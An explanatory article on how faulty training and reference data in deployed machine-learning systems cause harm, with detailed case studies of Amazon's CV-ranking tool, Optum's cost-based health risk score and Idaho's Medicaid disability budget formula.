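# Data quality failures in deployed machine-learning systems and the harms they caused

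## How faulty data turn into harm

A machine-learning system derives its rule from recorded examples, whereas a conventional program follows a rule that somebody wrote. Lenders use machine learning to score applicants, hospitals to read scans and police forces to search photographs. Because the rule comes from the records, a mistake or gap in them can affect people who never saw the records and had no say in them. Specialists usually define data quality as fitness for use, so a table good enough for sending out bills may be a poor basis for deciding who needs treatment.

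Systems that score or classify people mostly use supervised learning, in which a model learns its rule from recorded examples called training data. Each example has a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict. Once in use, some systems also search or compare against other records, called reference data, such as a police photo database. Errors in reference data can cause harm even if the training went well.

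### Training, testing and deployment

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe how an imaginary lender builds a model to predict whether people will repay a loan. The lender gathers details of 1,000 people, such as income, occupation and debts, and a label showing whether each person repaid a loan. It trains the model on 600 of these examples, using software that adjusts the model step by step to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The developers try several versions and pick the one that does best on another 100 examples, the validation set. After choosing a model, they use the last 300 examples, the test set, for the first time to count how often it predicts the label correctly.

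Deployment involves further choices. The model produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide which scores qualify for a loan. Staff need a screen that shows the result, and applicants may need a way to contest it. Suresh and Guttag point out that new applicants may not resemble the people in the original sample.

What the lender computes from the test set is an average:

test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

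A model's test error is its average penalty over the test cases, where the simplest penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The lender wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the new cases that could come from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the test error is a valid estimate of the expected error. The developers must not have used the test cases to build the model, the cases must be independent draws from the same population, and there must be enough of them.

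A model can score well in testing even when its labels are wrong. Suppose that an insurer wrongly refused some past claims and that a developer randomly splits its records into training and test sets. Both sets will contain about the same proportion of wrong refusals, so the model learns to repeat them and is scored as correct when it does. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, quote a credit-assessment developer in India who said that 10–15% of past decisions on insurance claims were inaccurate. On a test set drawn from such records, a model that reproduced every past decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%, while a model that judged every claim correctly would score 85–90%.

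People missing from the archive are also missing from the test set, so testing does not reveal the model's failures on them. The remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from people or places not used to build it. Even a small change of source can matter. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, describe how Recht and colleagues in 2019 assembled a new test set closely related to the original for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures. Classifiers that had done well on the old pictures were notably less accurate on the new ones. External validation is less help with bad labels, since a second hospital or insurer may record the same wrong answer for the same reason.

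### The kinds of fault

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error in tabular data and sorts them into missing, incorrect and redundant data. A salary of −65,000 is easy to catch, but a tax number of 12 345 678 901 that a clerk typed because the form refused a blank is harder, because it looks like a real value. A row that nobody entered is the hardest to catch. Bhadauria and colleagues note that inspecting the table usually cannot reveal the gap, and that finding it requires an outside source or a prior expectation of what the table should hold.

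A dataset with no false entries can still be unrepresentative. Data are representative if they cover the groups and situations the system will encounter well enough for it to work on them. Developers fall short of this if they use records from Boston for a system in Indianapolis (an example from Suresh and Guttag), or thirty-year-old records from Boston for a system in Boston today. Uneven sampling also makes data unrepresentative. ImageNet was meant to cover natural images in general, but about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on them was significantly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Bhadauria and colleagues treat this kind of bias as a form of missing data, though one that requires judgement. A breast-cancer dataset contains few men because few men get the disease,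 so it may be complete and still be useless for a model that has to work on men.

A proxy label stands in for what one wants to know, so it can be recorded accurately and still mislead. Examples are a diagnosis used for a disease, an arrest for a crime and, in one US health-care score, the cost of care for the severity of illness. Proxy labels cause problems when their relationship to the truth differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag cite COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Police watch minority communities more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and the model wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk significantly more often than white defendants. A related problem, which arose in welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, is selective labels, which exist only for the cases someone chose to examine and so reflect that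 choice. A firm that inspects one factory more often than the others will record more mistakes there, and may then inspect it even more often because of that record.

Unstructured input, such as free text, images or sound, has no fixed fields, so a system must first extract usable information from it. Suresh and Guttag also describe a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which words that would suggest aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. Annotators from the community could recognise the lyrics, but a general-purpose language tool would not. Bhadauria and colleagues limit their catalogue to tables and leave text documents to later work.

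Provenance is the documented origin of data: who collected them, when, where, how and with what permission. Without it, developers have to guess. A clean-energy developer told Sambasivan and colleagues about having to assume the timestamps of power-plant readings, which then did not match the satellite data. Unknown provenance also leaves developers without the means to find errors or to find out whether someone took the data without consent, though it is not itself an error in any record. Bhadauria and colleagues classify taking data without consent as a violation of legal rules. In their example, personal details that employees supplied for emergencies, all of which may be correct, later appear in a marketing dataset.

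These faults differ in what they do to accuracy, and some can do harm while leaving it untouched.

| Fault | Effect on accuracy in use | Harm from a model that tests as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing records | Lowers it, whether the fault lies in training data or in the file of the person under assessment | Possible if the test records contain the same errors |
| Unrepresentative coverage | Lowers it for the groups left out, often with little effect on the average | Yes, to those groups |
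| Proxy labels | Can stay high for the label and be low for the thing of interest | Yes |
| Selective labels | Unknown for people nobody examined | Yes |
| Unstructured input | Lowers it when live material differs from the training material | Possible if the test material was cleaner than the live material |
| Unknown provenance | No fixed effect, and no way to check | Yes, if the origin conceals another fault |
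| Data taken without consent | None, and more data may even raise it | Yes, to the people whose data they are |

Suresh and Guttag add a case that data cleaning cannot fix, in which the data are "perfectly measured and sampled" but describe an unequal world. Their example is word embeddings, numerical representations of words that software derives from large bodies of text. These associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the texts do, and they carry the stereotype into any translation program or chatbot built on them.

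### What an average conceals

Accuracy figures usually cover everyone in the test set, so they can conceal a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 90% of test cases come from a group with an error rate of 1%, and 10% from a group with an error rate of 10%. The average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, so the model's accuracy is 98.1%. In a test of 10,000 cases there would be 90 errors in the large group and 100 in the small one, so a tenth of the people would bear more than half of the errors. If the developers then halved the large group's error rate, the average would fall to 1.45%, but the small group's rate would still be 10%.

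*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on artificial stand-ins for research participants, notes that a full-sample figure is a weighted average in which the largest groups dominate. It recommends also reporting the result for the worst-served group. Standard test sets have made the problem worse. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one common collection of face photographs and 4.4% of another, according to figures that Suresh and Guttag take from Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face analysis. In the second collection, even a 30% error rate for these women would add only about 1.3 percentage points to the average error rate.

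A system can also be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of mistakes about them. For this reason, *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) favours reporting false positives, where the system flags someone it should not, separately from false negatives, where it misses someone it should flag. In police work, a false positive may send officers to an innocent person's home.

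In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The model classified 87% of 22,281 test images correctly, but it detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts. It was correct on 94% of the other images. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that called every heart normal would have been about 85% accurate.

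When Bissoto and colleagues then divided the images by recorded traits, such as the patient's sex, age or race or the angle of the X-ray, the model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across the groups. When they used an algorithm to cluster the images by the model's predictions and by visual similarity, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 resulting subgroups, and the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98%. In the subgroup with 98% detection, the model called nearly every image positive and was right about only 2% of the normal hearts. They acknowledge that some of the spread in accuracy may reflect how common the condition was in each subgroup, which varied from 8% to 61%, but the share detected does not depend on that.

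This was a research model, and no patient's treatment depended on it. Buyers of commercial devices often lack the figures to make even the coarser comparison. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that less than 4% of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with information on race or ethnicity, and less than 19% with information on age subgroups.

### Data cascades

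In an early attempt to learn how often such faults cause trouble in practice, Sambasivan and other Google researchers interviewed 53 practitioners who were building systems for fields such as health care, farming, credit and conservation. The interviews took place between May and July 2020, with 23 practitioners in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers defined a "data cascade" as a chain of events in which a data problem causes compounding trouble later on. Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

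The most common trigger, at 54.7%, was using systems trained on clean data in messier real-world conditions. Specks of dust on images made models for eye disease fail, and even slight movements of a roadside camera made a system miss traffic violations. Developers' lack of knowledge of the field they were working in came next, at 43.4%. Conflicting incentives followed, at 32.1%, often because nurses, patrollers or farmers had to collect data on top of their ordinary work for little or no extra pay. Poor documentation was the least common, at 20.8%.

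*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) describes a wildlife project in India that deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers with local knowledge disputed the predicted locations, and most of the attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the patrollers, already short of resources, had followed the predictions, they might have crowded into some areas and left others unguarded. The paper also reports that cascades that began with changes in the physical world took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment.

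The study's figures need some care because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and relied on participants' accounts of projects from 2020 or before. The 92% figure is a share of practitioners and doesn't measure how many systems failed or how many people were harmed.

### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

Amazon found a fault in the data behind an experimental recruiting tool, but no one learned whether the fault had hurt anyone. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report of 10 October 2018, describes the project, citing five people familiar with it. From 2014 a team at Amazon built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. Amazon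 had received these CVs over ten years, mostly from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not rate candidates for software and other technical jobs gender-neutrally. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to neutralise the particular terms it had found, but the models could still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were close to random.

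Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and withdrew the system, though a much reduced version remained in use for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

Retellings of the Amazon story make the fault in the data seem clearer than it is. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical models that perform poorly for women. The first detects heart attacks, and it improves when its developer adds more women's records. The second predicts the suitability of job candidates from CVs and ratings assigned by people. Adding many more women does not improve it, because the ratings themselves are biased. If Amazon's models learned from recruiters' past choices, they resembled the second case, and a more balanced set of CVs would have done little good. Dastin reports that the models learned from patterns in submitted CVs, but does not say what served as the label.

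Nobody measured any harm to applicants. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. To determine whether the tool harmed applicants, an investigator would need the CVs it scored, the decisions recruiters then made, and an estimate of what they would have decided without the scores. The Reuters account contains none of these. Critics of automated hiring acknowledged to Dastin that applicants might never know an employer was using such a tool, so applicants could hardly have started an inquiry.

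### Individual and societal harm

Faulty data and wrong outputs are not harms in themselves. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 incidents, Hoffmann (2025) requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and a harm that occurred. By that standard, a biased score that no recruiter acted on is at most a potential harm. Hoffmann also separates AI failures (errors, malfunctions and bias) from failures of human oversight and from "integration harm", an unintended consequence of putting a system into a particular setting. Faulty data mostly cause harm through AI failures, but the other two can be present in the same case, for example if an official accepts a wrong result that a quick check of the file would have exposed.

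Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as someone whom the police wrongly arrest, who loses a benefit or who does not get the care they need. Measuring it means counting the people harmed and showing from case files, court judgments or payment records that the system's output contributed. A model's error rate cannot replace this count, because staff may have overruled some of the wrong outputs and others may have changed nothing. Even a proper count will tend to underrepresent harms that are hard to see. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Hoffmann's study, distinguishes tangible harm, which others can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. An OECD article, *Name it to tame it*, notes that financial loss or the number of people affected may be quantifiable, while damage to reputation may be harder to quantify.

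Societal harm falls on groups or the public, and includes disparities between groups, costs to taxpayers, and research based on faulty data. A single case file can't show it. Establishing a disparity requires rates for each group, based on how many people the system assessed, how many it got wrong, and what happened to them as a result. Measuring the public cost requires accounts that separate the cost of the failure from the normal cost of running the service. Assessing the harm to research requires finding the studies that used the data and checking whether their results change when the bad records are removed, which is much more work than counting citations.

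Existing collections of incidents do not fill the gap. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive, had gathered more than 1,200 incidents in about five years. But it depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents whatever attracts attention. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each of these incidents on 13 kinds of harm with five levels of severity. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as a slightly higher error rate for one group over hundreds of thousands of routine decisions.

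Data taken without consent fit this scheme badly. A person whose private messages a company has used for training has a grievance before the model produces any output, and may never encounter the model. Under Hoffmann's definition, AI harm occurs only once the system does something, such as repeating a private detail to a stranger. Data-protection law applies earlier. Bhadauria and colleagues explain that using personal data for a new purpose without the required consent already violates the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In such a case, one can count the people whose data the company took and the records it took from them, but neither number depends on the model's accuracy.

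## A US health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for people with complex, long-term illnesses. Patients see specially trained nurses and get extra primary-care appointments for closer monitoring, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients by risk. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer, sold one of the most widely used products. The software's score predicted what a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used it to judge how much care the patient needed.

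Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed that the score understated the needs of Black patients. The score used cost as a proxy for illness, but US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind, including Optum's, to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

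Ideally, a hospital would give places to the patients the programme would help most. Finding them requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which is difficult, so hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A developer then only has to predict need, but Optum's model predicted cost instead. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost was a fair substitute for need and accepted the assumption about benefit.

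### Health at equal risk scores

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They studied its primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were in risk-based contracts, under which hospitals take on some of the financial risk of care. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. Their average age was 51, and all had insurance. Many appeared in more than one year, so the data covered 100,009 patient-years.

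The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' health records. The software computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims, and the researchers compared it with the patient's health in the year it was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood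 pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The researchers simulated a correction to estimate the effect on program places. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% of this sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so the total for Black patients would have risen from roughly 530 to 1,400 patient-years.

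These percentages are shares of the patients whom the score flagged automatically. The abstract by Obermeyer and colleagues describes them as shares of patients "receiving additional help", but enrolment also depended on doctors. The simulation that produced the 46.5% used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a hospital choosing patients in advance does not know, so the figure is not a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

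### Accurate on cost, wrong on need

The model's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, each with four chronic conditions. Patient A sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Patient B can rarely get time off work for appointments, and his care costs $2,400 per condition, or $9,600 a year. A model uses last year's bills to predict the same costs for next year, and both predictions are exactly right. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, A gets a place and B does not. B would qualify only if he developed a fifth condition, assuming the same cost per condition.

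The same arithmetic applies to whole groups. If care costs k dollars per condition in a group, members with a predicted cost of R dollars have R/k conditions. A predicted cost of $12,000 therefore means four conditions in A's group and five in B's, and care for people in both groups does end up costing $12,000 each.

A score is calibrated if outcomes match what it predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given score meant the same for both races:

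E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is the outcome of interest, and E is the average of Y among patients with that score. With cost as Y, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The equation did not hold with chronic conditions as Y, but an auditor who checked the model only against cost, its own label, would have found little wrong with it.

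Both results are possible because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. A simple comparison of average costs would have hidden this gap. Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so they cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their care also involved less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

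The study did not isolate the cause of the spending gap. Lack of insurance cannot explain it, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare can keep poorer patients from getting care, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system may also contribute. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

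### Changing the label

If the label caused the disparity, a model trained to predict a different label should produce a smaller disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way on two-thirds of their data, again leaving out race, and tested them on the remaining third. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

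| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Those patients accounted for more of the illness in the sample and less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have had some reason to keep predicting total cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, which makes avoidable cost a more sensible target than total cost.

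Chronic conditions are also a proxy for illness, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who seldom see a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are. If this affects Black patients more often, the new label would still understate their needs, though by less than cost does.

Obermeyer and colleagues, who took no money from the developer, contacted it only after completing their analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer kept the model design but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

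Cost remained part of the index after this fix, although PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* described it as a switch from financial to biological data. The 84% figure is the reduction in excess conditions at equal scores, not a count of patients who gained a place. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they aimed to include the improvements in a future round of development, but it is unclear whether Optum ever used a new label in the product it sold. According to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health-care algorithms.

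### Optum's reply and the role of doctors

The paper did not name the developer, but the Daily Herald reported that Optum acknowledged the software was its own. In *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Morse quotes the company's reply that the cost model was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients, and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading. It also pointed out, correctly, that they had confirmed how well the model predicted cost, which nobody disputed.

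Obermeyer and colleagues could test the argument about doctors. Patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. The researchers simulated enrolling patients at random from each band of scores, at the same rate as the hospital did, and found that 18.3% would have been Black. They credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference between the two shares was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

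At this hospital, doctors' judgement did little to offset the score. The simulations could not include every administrative and human factor that affected enrolment, so they are only a rough guide to what doctors might have achieved. Another hospital might also have used different cut-offs or given its doctors better information. Optum's point that the customer decides how to use a score is fair, but this customer used it for its apparent purpose of finding patients for a care-management programme.

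### The unmeasured harm to patients

Obermeyer and colleagues measured unequal access to a programme. They did not follow the patients the score left out to see whether those patients went to hospital more often or died sooner than they would have with a place.

At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. These percentages indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many died because they missed a place.

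To estimate that, researchers would need to know how much the programme helps each kind of patient. Hospitals avoid this question by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. The developer's national data are not enough for the estimate either. They confirm that the scores understated illness well beyond one hospital, but places in the programme depended on each hospital's own rules.

### Regulators and discrimination law

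New York regulators responded on 25 October 2019, the date of the paper's issue of *Science*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the financial-services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive about Impact Pro, the product that contained the score. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model did what it was designed to do and the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. It is unclear whether the state took the matter further.

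In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a broader inquiry. He wrote to the chief executives of 30 hospitals and asked for a list of the commercial decision-making tools they used, according to the California Hospital Association. Bonta told KFF Health News that he believed the inquiry was the first of its kind. Its outcome is also unclear.

The federal government addressed such tools in a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, explains that these include both software and paper flowcharts, such as those used to assess a patient's health or eligibility for care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify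 where they use such tools. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology warned that the health department's enforcement plans had become less clear after it reorganised, changed its priorities and took several compliance resources offline.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and the department stated that the rest of the rule remained in force.

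Another change in 2026 may matter more for a score like Optum's. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that ends HHS's use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under a disparate-impact test, a practice that appears neutral can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group without good reason. Optum's model did not use race, and nobody has shown that the company meant to disadvantage Black patients, so unequal effects are the main evidence against it. Section 92.210 rests on a different law, and it is uncertain how the change will affect its enforcement.

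### Later tests of the score

Researchers have returned to the case to look for ways to detect or limit the problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines which inputs to use when the label is biased. For example, if the model had only the diagnoses of patients A and B, which are the same, it would predict the same cost for both, perhaps $10,800. Its cost predictions would be less accurate, but it would no longer rank A above B.

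*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The measure could help developers choose a label in advance. Among high-risk patients, it differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions.

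Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the score using artificial records published by Obermeyer and colleagues, because the real ones were confidential. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and detected no error overall. They then grouped patient-years by the features that best predicted illness. The prediction was too low for the sickest group, which held a third of the patient-years, and too high for the others, so the errors cancelled out overall.

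Black patients were over-represented in the sickest group, where the score was too low for both Black and White patients. Within that group, there was also a gap between the two races. Raising the scores of all very sick patients by the same amount would therefore reduce the disparity but not remove it.

This audit used data modelled on patients from 2013 to 2015, so it cannot show what products on sale in 2026 predict. Before the scandal, cost was the industry's usual measure. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including Optum's, by how accurately they predicted cost. Vendors usually keep their models proprietary, so finding out how many still use cost as the label would require either disclosure by the vendors or the kind of access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

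## Idaho's disability budgets calculated from faulty records

A lawsuit in Idaho gave outsiders access to a formula the state used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. These adults received Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. They qualified for a place in an institution but chose to live at home or in the community, where the state paid for their support. About 3,600 people took part in the programme.

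Many participants received lower budgets after the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the formula in July 2011, according to the legal-research service Midpage. Sixteen of them became the named plaintiffs in K.W. v. Armstrong, a class action that began in January 2012 and is ongoing. Most of what is known about the formula's data comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), in which Judge B. Lynn Winmill drew on sworn testimony from the department's staff.

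### How the formula set a budget

Each year an assessor visited the participant, usually spoke to a guardian or relative as well, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. For help with using the toilet, for example, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software turned each answer into a dollar amount and added it to a starting sum, called the constant:

budget = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

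Each x is an answer on the form, and each w is the dollar amount, positive or negative, for that answer. The 2011–12 calculation for one plaintiff, K.C., started from a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

The department built the formula by loading past participants' records into statistical software. Winmill does not call the formula a linear regression, but it has the form of one, with a constant and a set of weights fitted to past records. Linear regression usually picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's results and the recorded amounts. The records paired people's assessed needs with the claims Medicaid had paid for them, so past spending served as the label, much as it did in Optum's score.

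Suppose that ten past participants needed total support and that each one's care cost $50,000, but three of the records are missing half of the payments. The recorded average is then (7 × $50,000 + 3 × $25,000) / 10 = $42,500. A formula fitted to these records would set the budget of every later participant with the same needs $7,500 too low, even if the assessor filled in the form perfectly. A more complex model, such as a neural network, would make the same mistake if trained on the same records, because it too learns to match the recorded amounts. Its errors would also be harder to trace, since it has no list of dollar amounts to read.

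Idaho's formula also affected people more directly than Optum's score did. A doctor could recommend a patient with a low score, but an Idaho participant had to plan a year of services that cost no more than the budget. If the state rejected the plan and the participant appealed, the hearing officer could send the decision back for reconsideration but could not change the budget.

### The records behind the formula

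The department began with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 of them, or 37%, as plainly erroneous. Among the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the department's systems. Over 18% of the remaining records had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person, and 243 had obviously incomplete payment totals. The department loaded 998 records into its software, which could use only 733. Nobody at the department found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked crucial assessment data.

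Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused. That figure is correct only as a share of the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard. The department did not use 79% of the full 3,512 records when it built the formula.

Discarding bad records is better than learning from them, but the remaining sample of 733 under-represented Region 3, the area around Caldwell, according to Derrick Snow, the department's principal research analyst. He called the gap a "substantial difference" and attributed it to a change in how the region kept its database. The department argued that the losses did not matter because the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 might be large enough if the lost records were a random selection, but even a larger sample would have had the same problem if it had the same regional gap. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors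 pointed to unknown ones in the remaining records, and to poor quality control. He did not estimate how much these problems changed any particular person's budget.

Errors could also occur when the department applied the formula. Each assessment included a test called the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, which used a booklet of about 20 pages to score a person's abilities and problem behaviours. The assessor copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. According to Winmill, a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

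The department knew that the formula would set some people's budgets too low. One of its programme managers, Jean Christensen, estimated that about 15% of the 3,600 participants, or 540 people, might need more than their calculated budget. Snow put the share with inadequate budgets at up to 10%, or 360 people. The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could have too little while the average participant had enough.

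These were staff estimates, because the department had never checked how many budgets were too low. It also had not recalculated the formula every year, though it knew it needed to. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the formula but had received legal advice to stop during the lawsuit. The one human check was a reconsideration process in which staff reviewed the calculated figure, and 62% of budgets went up after it. If people had to ask for this review, those with the worst budgets probably asked most often, so 62% is not the error rate for the whole programme. The increases were still a clear warning, and the department later abolished the process.

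### The cuts and their effects

The Associated Press (2016) reported that the plaintiffs said the state had cut their benefits by as much as 40%. It is unclear how many of the 3,600 participants lost money, or how large the typical cut was. In March 2014 Winmill let the case proceed for everyone in the programme and ordered the department to restore their earlier budgets. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho (2014), which represented the plaintiffs, estimated that the injunction would restore over $16 million in assistance.

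The first plaintiff, K.W., was 30 years old when the case began and had been assessed as having the abilities of a 15-month-old, according to Courthouse News. The plaintiffs feared that the cuts would force people like K.W. out of their family homes and into institutions. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014) reports that Winmill cited severely disabled people who could no longer afford therapy and other care they needed.

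The court never determined how many people the cuts had harmed in this way. In 2016 both sides asked Winmill to rule on whether reduced budgets put the named plaintiffs at serious risk of entering an institution. He refused because their disabilities differed too much and some might have had other services to fall back on. He also did not separate the money people lost through bad records from what they lost through deliberate changes to the formula. The evidence shows that the state cut budgets with an unreliable formula, but not what each person would have received from a sound one.

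### Secrecy and the right to appeal

The 2011 letters stated participants' new budgets but did not explain why the amounts had fallen. When the plaintiffs asked how the department had calculated them, officials called the formula a trade secret and said Idaho's public records law did not require them to release it. The Associated Press reported that the state later retreated from this position, while the ACLU of Idaho says the lawsuit forced the state to reveal the formula early on.

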